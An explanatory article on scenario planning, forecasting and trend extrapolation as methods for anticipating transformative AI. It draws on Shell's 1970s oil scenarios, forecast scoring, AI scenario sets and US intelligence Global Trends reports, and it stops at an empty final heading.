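# Scenario planning and trend extrapolation as ways of anticipating transformative AI

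## What scenarios, forecasts and trend lines are

People trying to anticipate the course of artificial intelligence (AI) use both scenario planning and trend extrapolation. A scenario planner writes several contrasting accounts of how the future could go and tests a decision against all of them. Someone who extrapolates a trend fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. The two methods often appear in the same document. For example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a near future with superhuman AI. It draws on trend lines and on wargames, exercises in which people play the parties to a conflict or crisis and face the consequences of one another's moves.

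Scenario planning and trend extrapolation developed separately. Herman Kahn, a defence analyst, worked from the late 1940s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, where he wrote reports as though people living in the future had written them. In 1961 he left to help found the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Strategic Management Insight's *Scenario Planning Explained* recounts how his ideas later reached Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which made scenarios famous in the 1970s. Trend extrapolation in computing goes back to Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers planned around this trend, known as "Moore's law", and writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in computing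 power per dollar to guess when an affordable machine would match the human brain.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and listed three ways for AI to qualify:

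- AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then remakes the world.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive a change on that scale.

AI can be transformative without being conscious or matching people at everything, so the term covers more than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. But AI that upended only one industry would fall well short of the definition. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

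### One question in four forms

Many forecasters care more about when AI will do most AI research than about any other date, because they expect full automation of that research to speed up AI progress enormously. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale for tracking this automation, from 0 (AI adds nothing to a research task) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this kind of rating to the company's own work. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company's model Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and did none of it fully on its own.

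Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress, a threshold she calls arbitrary. She adds that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, which is the wait they think is as likely to be too short as too long.

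**A scenario** would describe how AI might come to do most AI research and what the world would look like then. A planner might write three. In one, AI agents run nearly all experiments at two American companies by 2028, and governments find out late. In another, the share of research that AI leads rises to half and stays there, because people still have to choose which experiments are worth running. In the third, governments agree to slow the work down. The planner doesn't assign a probability to any of them. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate science panel, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and states that it is not a forecast. Scenarios can still include numbers. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC described how a narrative "storyline" and a set of calculated figures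 together make up a scenario.

In scenario planning, a predetermined element (Wack's term) is something that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, the children who will start school in England in 2030 have already been born. A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the decision and could go more than one way, such as government policy in the three stories above. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows which scenario is coming about. Anthropic's percentage could serve as one.

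*AI 2027* is a dated scenario, a single narrative with dates and figures, written so that readers can check it later. It sits awkwardly between a scenario and a forecast, because Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy but also described their story as one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when probability is concentrated in the early years but the remainder is spread over decades.

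A **forecast** gives a probability or range for an event or quantity that someone can check. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, made two such forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Their group, the AI Futures Project, also produced *AI 2027*. They expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, which they define roughly as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

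**As an extrapolated trend**, the question is where a particular line will be in a particular year. The same authors drew several lines. A straight line through recent progress in "research taste", the skill of judging which research is worth pursuing, reaches the level of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. An exponential curve through AI developers' staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work reaches it in mid-2028. An exponential has a constant doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Another popular series is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI sees a weakness in all such lines, because people extend what is easy to measure, and how close AI is to doing research has been hard to measure. Someone still has to decide what value on the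 line would count as reaching the milestone.

**As a projection**, the question is what would happen if certain assumptions held. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calculates in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) what follows if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In the median run of its model, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. An extrapolated trend is the simplest kind of projection, with one series and one assumption; METR's model combines several. Demographers have long worked this way. They take a known population, assume rates of birth, death and migration, and calculate the result. IPP's *Population projections* summarises the method as "if such trends continue, then such a population will result".

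People forget that projections depend on assumptions. The National Academies note that the US Census Bureau's projections are conditional, though many users may want to read them as unconditional forecasts. In *Forecasts and projections*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation says that a projection extends past trends, while a forecast also allows for planned or potential changes in policy. This distinction is hard to apply to the AI examples. Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which makes their forecast partly a projection by the regulator's definition. In the same post, they call for such a slowdown. If governments or companies took that advice, the forecast would no longer apply, and it would be neither right nor wrong.

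METR's 2032 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 also can't be compared directly, because they use different milestones and assumptions and were produced nine months apart, with new developments in between.

### Plausibility, probability and deep uncertainty

A story is plausible if it is internally consistent and nothing known rules it out. A plausible story can still be improbable, because detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a narrative has ten turns, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who is convinced by the narrative has learned that events could happen this way, but little about how likely that is.

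Probabilities must also sum to 100% when the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case. This rule doesn't apply to the planner's three scenarios, because they leave out some possibilities and the actual future may combine elements of each.

Whether to make numerical forecasts depends partly on the kind of uncertainty involved. A car insurer faces ordinary risk. It doesn't know which drivers will crash next year, but records of millions of drivers give it a good idea of how many will. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities. Convergence Analysis, a research group, places AI much nearer to deep uncertainty. AI experts disagree widely about how the technology will develop. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, but there is no record of earlier civilisations facing transformative AI.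 The group recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because working through scenarios helps people find the questions worth forecasting.

People can still estimate probabilities under deep uncertainty, but the uncertainty limits what the estimates can be used for. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10%, and called that view only moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. That was too imprecise for an insurer to set a premium, but enough for a grantmaker deciding whether the subject deserved attention.

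### How to score a forecast

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) used it in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* to grade people who were predicting world events for a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a forecaster gave each possible outcome and the result, which is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening, and so a 10% chance of not happening, scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

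- If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5 each time. (Some forecasting sites count only one of the two squares, which halves everything, so scores from different places need a check before anyone compares them.)

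Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe rather than exaggerating it. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42. Reporting 90% to look bolder gives a worse score of 0.50, and reporting 100% gives 0.60. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

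One forecast says little about a forecaster's skill, since events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.42. A calibrated colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest gets a better score, 0.18. The ability to tell wet days from dry ones is called resolution, and the Brier score improves with both calibration and resolution.

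A bare trend line gives no probability, so it has no Brier score. Its user can still measure how far off it was, in per cent or in months. If the line comes with a range, such as one meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, the user can also check the range's calibration.

### Three kinds of discontinuity

Trend lines fail when the world stops following the curve. The word discontinuity covers three different ways for this to happen.

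A **jump** is a sudden move off the trend line. On 3 October 1990, the population of the Federal Republic of Germany grew by about 16 million because East Germany joined it. A demographer could not have predicted that increase by extrapolating from birth rates. After a jump, growth may continue at its old rate, in which case the old trend line stays wrong by about the same proportion.

A **change of slope** is a lasting change in a trend's rate. China's economy began to grow much faster after the reforms of 1978 and continued to do so for about three decades. Any single year may not look dramatic, but the error from extending the old trend compounds. If a quantity that doubled every year starts doubling every six months, the old trend line is too low by a factor of two after one year and eight after three.

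An **unprecedented event** is an event of a type that does not appear in the data series. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed most of Europe's airspace for about six days. Decades of flight statistics included busy years and slumps but no continent-wide shutdown, so no curve fitted to them would have predicted one. Someone asked to imagine what could ground every aircraft in Europe might have thought of volcanic ash.

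### Why the records are hard to compare

Scenarios, forecasts and trend lines answer different questions, so it is hard to compare how often each has been right. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI is doing virtually all AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecast will have held up. METR's median will have missed by about five years, unless computing power or algorithms improved faster than its model assumed, in which case the projection will not have been tested because its conditions were not met. One of a planner's three scenarios will look much like what happened, but another would have fit just as well if progress had stalled, so the planner deserves little credit for the match.

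A fairer test of the scenarios is whether the people who worked through them made better decisions than they would have made otherwise. Applying this test requires knowing what they would have done without the exercise, which is seldom recorded. An accurate forecast can also fail the test. Someone may give a 90% chance to an event that then happens, and get a Brier score of 0.02, without affecting what anyone does.

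## How Shell built its scenarios and what they foresaw

Shell's planners had been describing an oil crisis to their managers for more than a year when Arab producers restricted oil supplies in October 1973 and prices soared. That story made scenario planning famous. After retiring from Shell, Wack (1985) told it in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Scenarios*, which also explains the method step by step. He was a planner describing his own success, and former colleagues and historians dispute parts of his account.

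### The first attempts

In the late 1960s Shell planned six years ahead using a system called the Unified Planning Machinery, which assumed a world much like the present one. Six years is short for an oil company, which may need five to bring a new plant into service. Shell therefore asked a dozen of its largest businesses to try looking fifteen years ahead. Wack, who then worked for Shell's French company, tried doing this with scenarios.

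He picked two uncertainties. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government, which favoured national oil companies, might keep its rules or relax them to comply with European Community policy. Combining these possibilities gave a 2×2 grid of four scenarios. The grid didn't help, because everyone already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the scenarios led to simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. Working out all four in the usual detail would also have almost quadrupled the planners' workload.

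The first scenarios for the whole company, in 1971, failed in the same way. One continued the existing plan. In the others, producer governments tripled their tax on oil, or economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power took business away from oil. Wack thought these were good scenarios by the usual standards, since they covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. He didn't think the managers feared uncertainty, since they routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find nothing. But they had geology to guide those decisions, and the scenarios gave them only a list of things that might happen.

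The 2×2 grid was never central to Shell's practice, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive. Many people now think of the grid as the Shell method. Wilkinson and Kupers trace this confusion to Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted grids at a consultancy.

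### Separating what was settled from what was open

By studying how the uncertainties in the French exercise affected one another, Wack found that some outcomes that looked open were already determined. He called these "predetermined elements" and used a flood on the Ganges to explain them. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper river, anyone who knows about it can predict a flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares a few days later. The planners looked for events that had already happened and would affect the oil market later.

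Shell's planners began with demand for oil. For many years the world's oil imports had grown by about one million barrels a day each year, and then by about two million. The increases looked set to become much larger in the mid-1970s. American natural gas production stopped growing in 1972, mining companies were not developing new coal because they expected nuclear power to replace it, and too few nuclear plants were running, so only imported oil could fill the gap. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year, and its demand for oil by some 20%.

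The planners then asked whether each exporting country would want to pump as much as the forecasts required. They sorted the countries by reserves and by "absorptive capacity", meaning the ability to spend oil income productively. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample oil but little use for so much money, and inflation would reduce the value of whatever they saved. Indonesia, Algeria and Venezuela could use the money but had limited reserves. The planners expected Iran's oil industry to find more oil than it pumped for about five years and less after that, which would give the government a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. No exporter had both plenty of oil and a strong motive to pump it as fast as importers wanted.

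The planners had been unsure whether supply would keep up with demand, but they now saw that it could do so only if several governments acted against their own interests. They still couldn't tell when the break would come, how far prices would rise or how the importing countries would react, so they built the new scenarios around those questions.

### The six scenarios of September 1972

The planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. In family A, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when oil companies and producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement they had made in Tehran. In family B, enough oil somehow remained available.

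| Scenario | What happens | What the planners thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted, and private companies solve the problem | Family A was the likeliest |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted, and governments step in | As above |
| A3 | Supply is disrupted, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows | As above |
| B1 | About ten years of low economic growth hold demand down | Implausible, because a boom was starting and voters would not accept the unemployment |
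| B2 | Producers and consumers all behave sensibly and the world muddles through | Artificial, but useful as a check |
| B3 | The industry finds and pumps all the oil that the forecasts call for | Needs three miracles |

The planners included Family B because Shell's managers believed in it. Wack summed up the managers' outlook as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". The planners worked out in detail what would have to happen for that outlook to be right, rather than contradicting the managers.

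The first miracle B3 required was geological. Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, and the scenario needed all the provinces to succeed together. If there were only three provinces and their chances were independent, the probability of that would be 0.3³, or just under 3%. The case against B3 therefore rested partly on a probability, although Shell's scenarios are known for carrying none. The second miracle was political, because exporters would have to be happy to run down their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that nobody would ever need spare capacity, since B3 left none anywhere. This meant there could be no wars in the region, no accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand.

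In 1973 the team dropped family B and, by Wack's account, made the disruption its baseline. Many executives were enjoying a boom and did not want to stop ordering refineries and tankers. The planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios for them, which the planners considered illusions. The first delayed the disruption by five years, about the time it takes to bring a new facility into service, and the second by fifteen years, about the time it takes to pay the facility off.

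The phantoms were meant to measure regret, the gap between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision in hindsight. Suppose a refinery would earn $50 million if growth continued and lose $200 million if the disruption came. The company would have a regret of $50 million if it cancelled the refinery and growth continued, and $200 million if it built the refinery and the disruption came. Building makes money on average only if the chance of disruption is below 20%. Managers who disagree about the odds may still agree that the chance is higher than 20%.

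### The record in prices and dates

Wack's article gives few prices. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, supplies some from the company's internal documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022) adds figures from the British government's archives, including scenarios by the Central Policy Review Staff, a government think-tank.

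| Date | Estimate | Dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Highest price for 1975 in Shell's probabilistic forecast | 2.75 |
| January 1973 | Shell's highest scenario, "Energy Crisis" | 6.15 |
| May 1973 | The British think-tank's highest scenario, "CRISIS" | 9 |
| Before 1974 | Jefferson's own guess, made to a Shell chairman | 10–12 |
| After the embargo | Actual price | about 9–12 |

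The last row combines two accounts. Turnbull records a fourfold rise, which would take the think-tank's starting price of $2.20 to about $9. Jefferson writes that the rise was in line with his expectations.

So the actual price was more than three times the ceiling of Shell's forecast, and one and a half to two times the price in its most alarming scenario. The scenario did better, but its writers also had two more years of news. The closest estimate of all was a single number from one well-informed man, with no scenarios attached. (He reported it half a century later, so it deserves some caution.)

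The expected date of the crisis also changed. In October 1971, David Barran of Shell and Victor Rothschild, the head of the government think-tank, warned Prime Minister Edward Heath of a world energy crisis ten to twenty-five years away. Eleven months later, Wack's team predicted the disruption for 1975. According to Jefferson, the January 1973 scenario book placed it sometime before 1980. The crisis began in October 1973. The planners understood why exporters would want to hold back oil, but a war between Israel and its neighbours set off the embargo, and they could not have predicted its date from their analysis of reserves and budgets.

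Accounts also differ on how sure the planners were. Wack writes that by 1973 they saw the disruption as predetermined. But Jefferson points out that in a report issued in May 1973, five months before the embargo, the planners described their own crisis scenario as "an extreme assumption". Wack also presents the 1973 scenarios as a river journey towards "the Rapids", an image that has become part of the legend. Jefferson dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo.

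### What managers did with the scenarios

After the September 1972 presentation, Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. The planners held long meetings with the next level of managers and thought they had won most of them over. Within months they found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack concluded that good scenarios were not enough and that planners had to change how managers pictured the world. He believed the 1973 scenarios did this, but admitted that the events of October persuaded anyone who still had doubts.

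Some of the decisions that followed from the scenarios were expensive mistakes. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power grew by displacing oil, and Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later recalled that his team's work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomic, which had a design for a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out its share. The scenario had been plausible, but some of Shell's staff had warned in 1971 that nuclear plants take a long time to build.

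The team also missed the second oil crisis of the decade. Jefferson had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one colleague on the scenario team supported it. He writes that Wack and Ted Newland, the two most senior planners, were "incorrigible optimists" who didn't take enough notice of growing instability in the Middle East. The Shah fell in early 1979, and oil prices rose sharply again.

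Most of Jefferson's examples of success are investments that Shell did not make. In the mid-1970s he persuaded the company's chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers restocking. In 1981 he argued successfully against expanding refineries in Europe, using a scenario called "Hard Times" in which oil prices rose and then fell.

In 2008 Shell published two scenarios reaching to 2050. In "Scramble", governments act slowly on climate change and countries turn to coal. In "Blueprints", they cooperate. Millett (2011), in *Thinking long-term*, notes that neither anticipated that year's record oil prices, the Great Recession or BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The recession is a more serious omission than the spill, because it began almost as the scenarios came out, while nobody should expect a story about 2050 to contain a particular oil spill. Wilkinson and Kupers add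 that the energy model behind the scenarios also did not allow for the American shale gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima nuclear accident. But the team had already used the model to explore a deep recession. Within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the team gave Shell's executives new scenarios of recession and recovery, and Millett reports that these influenced decisions in 2009 and 2010.

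### Scenarios as a way to influence governments

In 1972 Shell's management also decided to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. Wack mentions this in passing, but some historians consider it central. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) argues that Shell used scenarios to defend its position when OPEC, the exporters' organisation, was claiming control over oil, and environmentalists were arguing that natural resources set limits to growth. She finds that scenario after scenario contrasts a prosperous world run by markets and multinational companies with a declining world run by interfering states.

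Turnbull traces Shell's influence on the British government. Rothschild had been Shell's research director, and his think-tank employed several people on loan from the company. The think-tank's energy report of May 1973 used three scenarios, with oil at $3.75, $6 and $9, while the Treasury and the trade department still expected prices to fall. Shell wanted importing countries to weaken OPEC by saving energy and developing other fuels, without nationalising oil companies.

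Shell's warnings were self-interested, and they were right about the direction of prices. When a planner warns governments of a crisis in the hope that they will prevent it, the forecast shouldn't be judged wrong just because the crisis never comes. That concern hardly applies here, because Wack's team concluded that governments would react only after the event.

### Did scenarios make Shell successful?

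Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving member of Shell's scenario team, and current and former top executives. They write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, including the 1970s oil crises. Both had worked for Shell, so they had every reason to report an example if they had found one. This casts doubt on the usual story that scenarios prepared Shell for 1973 and that it overtook its rivals as a result.

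The dates also make the story less plausible. The embargo came thirteen months after the September 1972 presentation. If a new facility takes five years to bring into service, Shell could not have built a different business in that time. It could have cancelled some orders and reacted faster once the crisis began. Wack claims that it did react faster, and says that Shell gave its national companies more freedom in how they responded. But Shell was already unusually decentralised before it had any scenarios.

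BP also foresaw trouble and gave the British government a similar warning in 1971. Shell had other advantages, including the large Brent oil field in the North Sea, which it discovered with Esso that year.

The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy at all and considers them more a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that they did influence the company. Jefferson's account supports Turnbull here, though the nuclear purchase shows that the scenarios could influence Shell without benefiting it.

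The most plausible example of Shell benefiting from its scenarios dates from 1981. According to the editors' introduction to Wack's article, other oil companies stockpiled after war broke out between Iran and Iraq, while Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. If the scenarios prompted that sale, they earned Shell many times what they cost. But this is one episode, and nobody has shown what Shell's traders would have done without the planners. Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that scenarios written for a particular project or country did improve decisions, and that the global ones helped "only indirectly". Shell's history has no control group, so researchers have turned to controlled experiments to test the method.

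### The case for using scenarios on AI

In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, written for Convergence Analysis, Katzke (2024) argues for applying the method to existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Katzke starts from the failures of forecasting. AI experts disagree widely, and in a large survey their answers changed with the wording of the questions. In a tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated for months without agreeing about AI. Governments have to choose policies anyway, so Katzke proposes checking how each policy would perform in several futures.

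Bad forecasts are a reason to try something else, but they don't show that scenarios work better. Katzke also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone will have to decide which scenarios are more likely. That is still forecasting, but it is a narrower problem because a government needs to estimate only the odds that would change its choice, as with the refinery.

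Katzke's more original point is that whether one factor is good or bad can depend on another, which a planner who scores each factor separately will miss. Considered alone, twenty years until AI matches human abilities looks better than five. But if such AI turns out to be easy to make safe, five years may be better, because people would get the benefits sooner.

The number of possible scenarios grows very fast as factors are added. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of ten factors with five possible values each, which makes 9,765,625 scenarios (5¹⁰). Someone who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need more than eighteen years.

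### Cutting millions of scenarios down to a few

The simplest remedy is to look at one factor at a time. Hua and Belfield did this when they studied how well EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their five factors made 486 combinations, too many to analyse individually. Looking at each factor separately meant they could not see the interactions that Katzke worries about. A planner can also keep only the factors that matter to one organisation, or only the most severe values of each factor.

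Another option is to use experts' answers to find the clusters. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) had 14 factors with 15,116,544 possible combinations. They asked experts what they expected for each factor and used a computer to group the answers into four scenarios. Katzke objects that the scenarios can be only as good as the experts' forecasts, and that the reason for using scenarios was that such forecasts are unreliable.

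The computer method that they used belongs to a family called morphological analysis. Ritchey credits it to Fritz Zwicky, who developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the 1930s and 1940s. It works like this:

1. List the factors and the possible values of each.
2. Compare the values two at a time, and strike out every pair that could not occur together.
3. Delete every scenario that contains a struck-out pair.
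4. Group what remains into a few types.

The second step cuts the number of judgements from almost ten million to 1,125, which a small team could get through in a few days. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with five values per factor, each pair has 25 possible combinations of values, which makes 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to judge. Each combination that the team strikes out removes 5⁸ = 390,625 scenarios, or 4% of the total.

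*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes how Norwegian defence planners used this method. They combined four factors (who acts against Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means) and reduced the combinations to six types of threat, from strategic attack to crime. They could rule out a combination because it was logically impossible or because they judged that it would not happen. The second reason is much riskier, since Shell's forecasters would have used it in January 1971 to rule out oil at ten dollars a barrel, a price it later reached.

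### Five scenarios for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to write a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. The centre's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

- **Plateau:** AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.
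- **Big AI:** A few companies sell capable AI agents and come to control the market.
- **Diplomacy:** A serious AI incident slows development.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete through large state-backed projects.
- **Take-off:** AI automates AI research, and progress accelerates to superhuman systems.

Each scenario has two endings, which makes ten stories in all. The Centre for Future Generations assigned no likelihoods to them.

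The two questions make the set look like Wack's French grid, but its authors started from 25 factors. They reduced these to nine yes-or-no questions with precise thresholds, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict powerful models. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The authors then ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that they thought did not fit together. For example, they excluded an arms race in a world where AI cannot speed up its own development, because they thought governments would not care enough. The four such rules they publish as examples would alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210. They did the rest by judgement, with comments from 20 outside experts.

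Some of the pruning is questionable. The authors left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, though they acknowledge that such a future is not unlikely. The share of the ten endings that go badly is therefore a poor guide to the real odds. Another rule excludes any future that has no treaty, a developer at least a year ahead of all others, and an American lead over China of less than a year. Read literally, this rule removes futures in which a Chinese company is far ahead.

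The stories contain predetermined elements in Wack's sense. In Plateau, investors lose interest in AI, but the largest models keep growing until mid-2026 because companies have already paid for the data centres and started building them.

A government can use these scenarios the way Shell's companies used theirs, by testing a decision against each one. Suppose a European country wants to run its public services on AI models that anyone can download and modify. In one ending of Plateau, this works well because free models keep prices low and make AI widely available. In the other, a group of researchers removes the safeguards from a powerful free model in December 2027, and criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. In Big AI, the US moves towards restricting such models after a series of deepfake scandals. The country might still go ahead,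 but it would first pay for better cyber defences for small organisations and make sure it could switch suppliers.

The authors stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025. Plateau's central claim was that AI progress would flatten by late 2026, but progress has continued. Plateau did get some details right, such as software teams using coding agents routinely by mid-2026. It was never assigned a probability, so it can't be scored as a failed forecast. A planner can still drop the scenarios whose assumptions have failed and write new ones, as Shell did with family B in 1973.

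## Long-range futures work in intelligence agencies

Between 1997 and 2021, the US National Intelligence Council published seven reports, called *Global Trends*, on what the world might look like 15 to 20 years later. The council gives policymakers the intelligence agencies' shared view on major questions and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It aimed to have each report ready early in a presidential term. ODNI's web page *National Intelligence Council* describes the reports' aim as preparing readers for "an array of possible futures" rather than making a specific prediction.

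### How the council wrote *Global Trends*

For the 2020 edition, finished in 2004, the council heard from Ged Davis, a former head of Shell's scenario work, and held conferences on five continents. For the 2035 edition, published in 2017, its staff spoke to some 2,500 people in about 35 countries.

The authors then separated what they thought was settled from what was open. The 2030 edition, from 2012, shows this most clearly. "Megatrends", such as ageing populations, were changes that the council expected in any future. "Game-changers", such as whether the world economy would become more prone to crises, could go more than one way. These are close to Wack's predetermined elements and critical uncertainties. The council combined the game-changers into four "alternative worlds":

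- **Stalled Engines:** The United States turns inward and globalisation stalls.
- **Fusion:** China and the United States cooperate, and other countries join them.
- **Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle:** Inequality grows within and between countries. (The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality.)
- **Nonstate World:** Cities, companies, charities and rich individuals take the lead on global problems.

None of the four had a numerical probability.

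### What the reports got right and wrong

The reports also contained many plain predictions, and readers can now check some of them.

| Edition | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (published 2000) | The US economy could suffer a long downturn if foreigners lost confidence in it | A deep recession began in 2007, but it started with American mortgages |
| 2020 (published 2004) | The world economy would be about 80% larger in 2020 than in 2000 | It was roughly 70% larger at market exchange rates, and over 90% larger after adjusting for local prices |
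| 2025 (published 2008) | China would have the second largest economy by 2025 | It did by 2010 |
| 2025 (published 2008) | A new respiratory illness could cause a pandemic | Covid-19 spread worldwide in 2020 |
| 2030 (published 2012) | China's economy would overtake America's a few years before 2030 | In 2025 it was still less than two-thirds as large at market exchange rates |

Before starting on the 2030 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the first four editions. The council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* reports that the reviewers thought the series had the direction right ("China up, Russia down") but kept underestimating the speed of change. They also wanted more on crises and discontinuities, and suggested wargames as a way to explore them. The 2030 edition then seems to have overcorrected on speed when it predicted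 that China's economy would overtake that of the United States. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy was larger by the later 2010s, but at market exchange rates it now looks very unlikely to overtake on time.

The pandemic warning has become the series' best-known success. A box in the 2025 edition, *Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic* (2008), described a highly transmissible respiratory illness with no adequate countermeasures, and countries struggling to control people's movements. The 2035 edition included an imaginary "global pandemic of 2023" that cut travel and trade. These passages described what was coming well, but a pandemic was not improbable. Three influenza pandemics struck in the century before 2008. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 17 years was 1 − e^(−0.03 × 17), or about 40%. A mild one, swine flu, arrived in 2009.

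The council deserves less credit on the financial crisis. The 2015 edition raised the possibility of a severe American downturn but gave a different cause. The 2025 edition discussed the crisis but came out two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

AI was a clearer miss. For the 2025 edition, the council commissioned a study of civilian technologies that could affect American interests by 2025. The six it selected were treatments to slow ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and everyday objects connected to the internet. AI had no entry of its own. No trend in 2008 pointed clearly to the current AI boom, because the neural-network results that started it came four years later. But Moravec and Kurzweil had been writing about human-level machines for years, and the council could have included them as a possibility. By March 2026, AI was the first item in the technology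 chapter of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

### The end of the series

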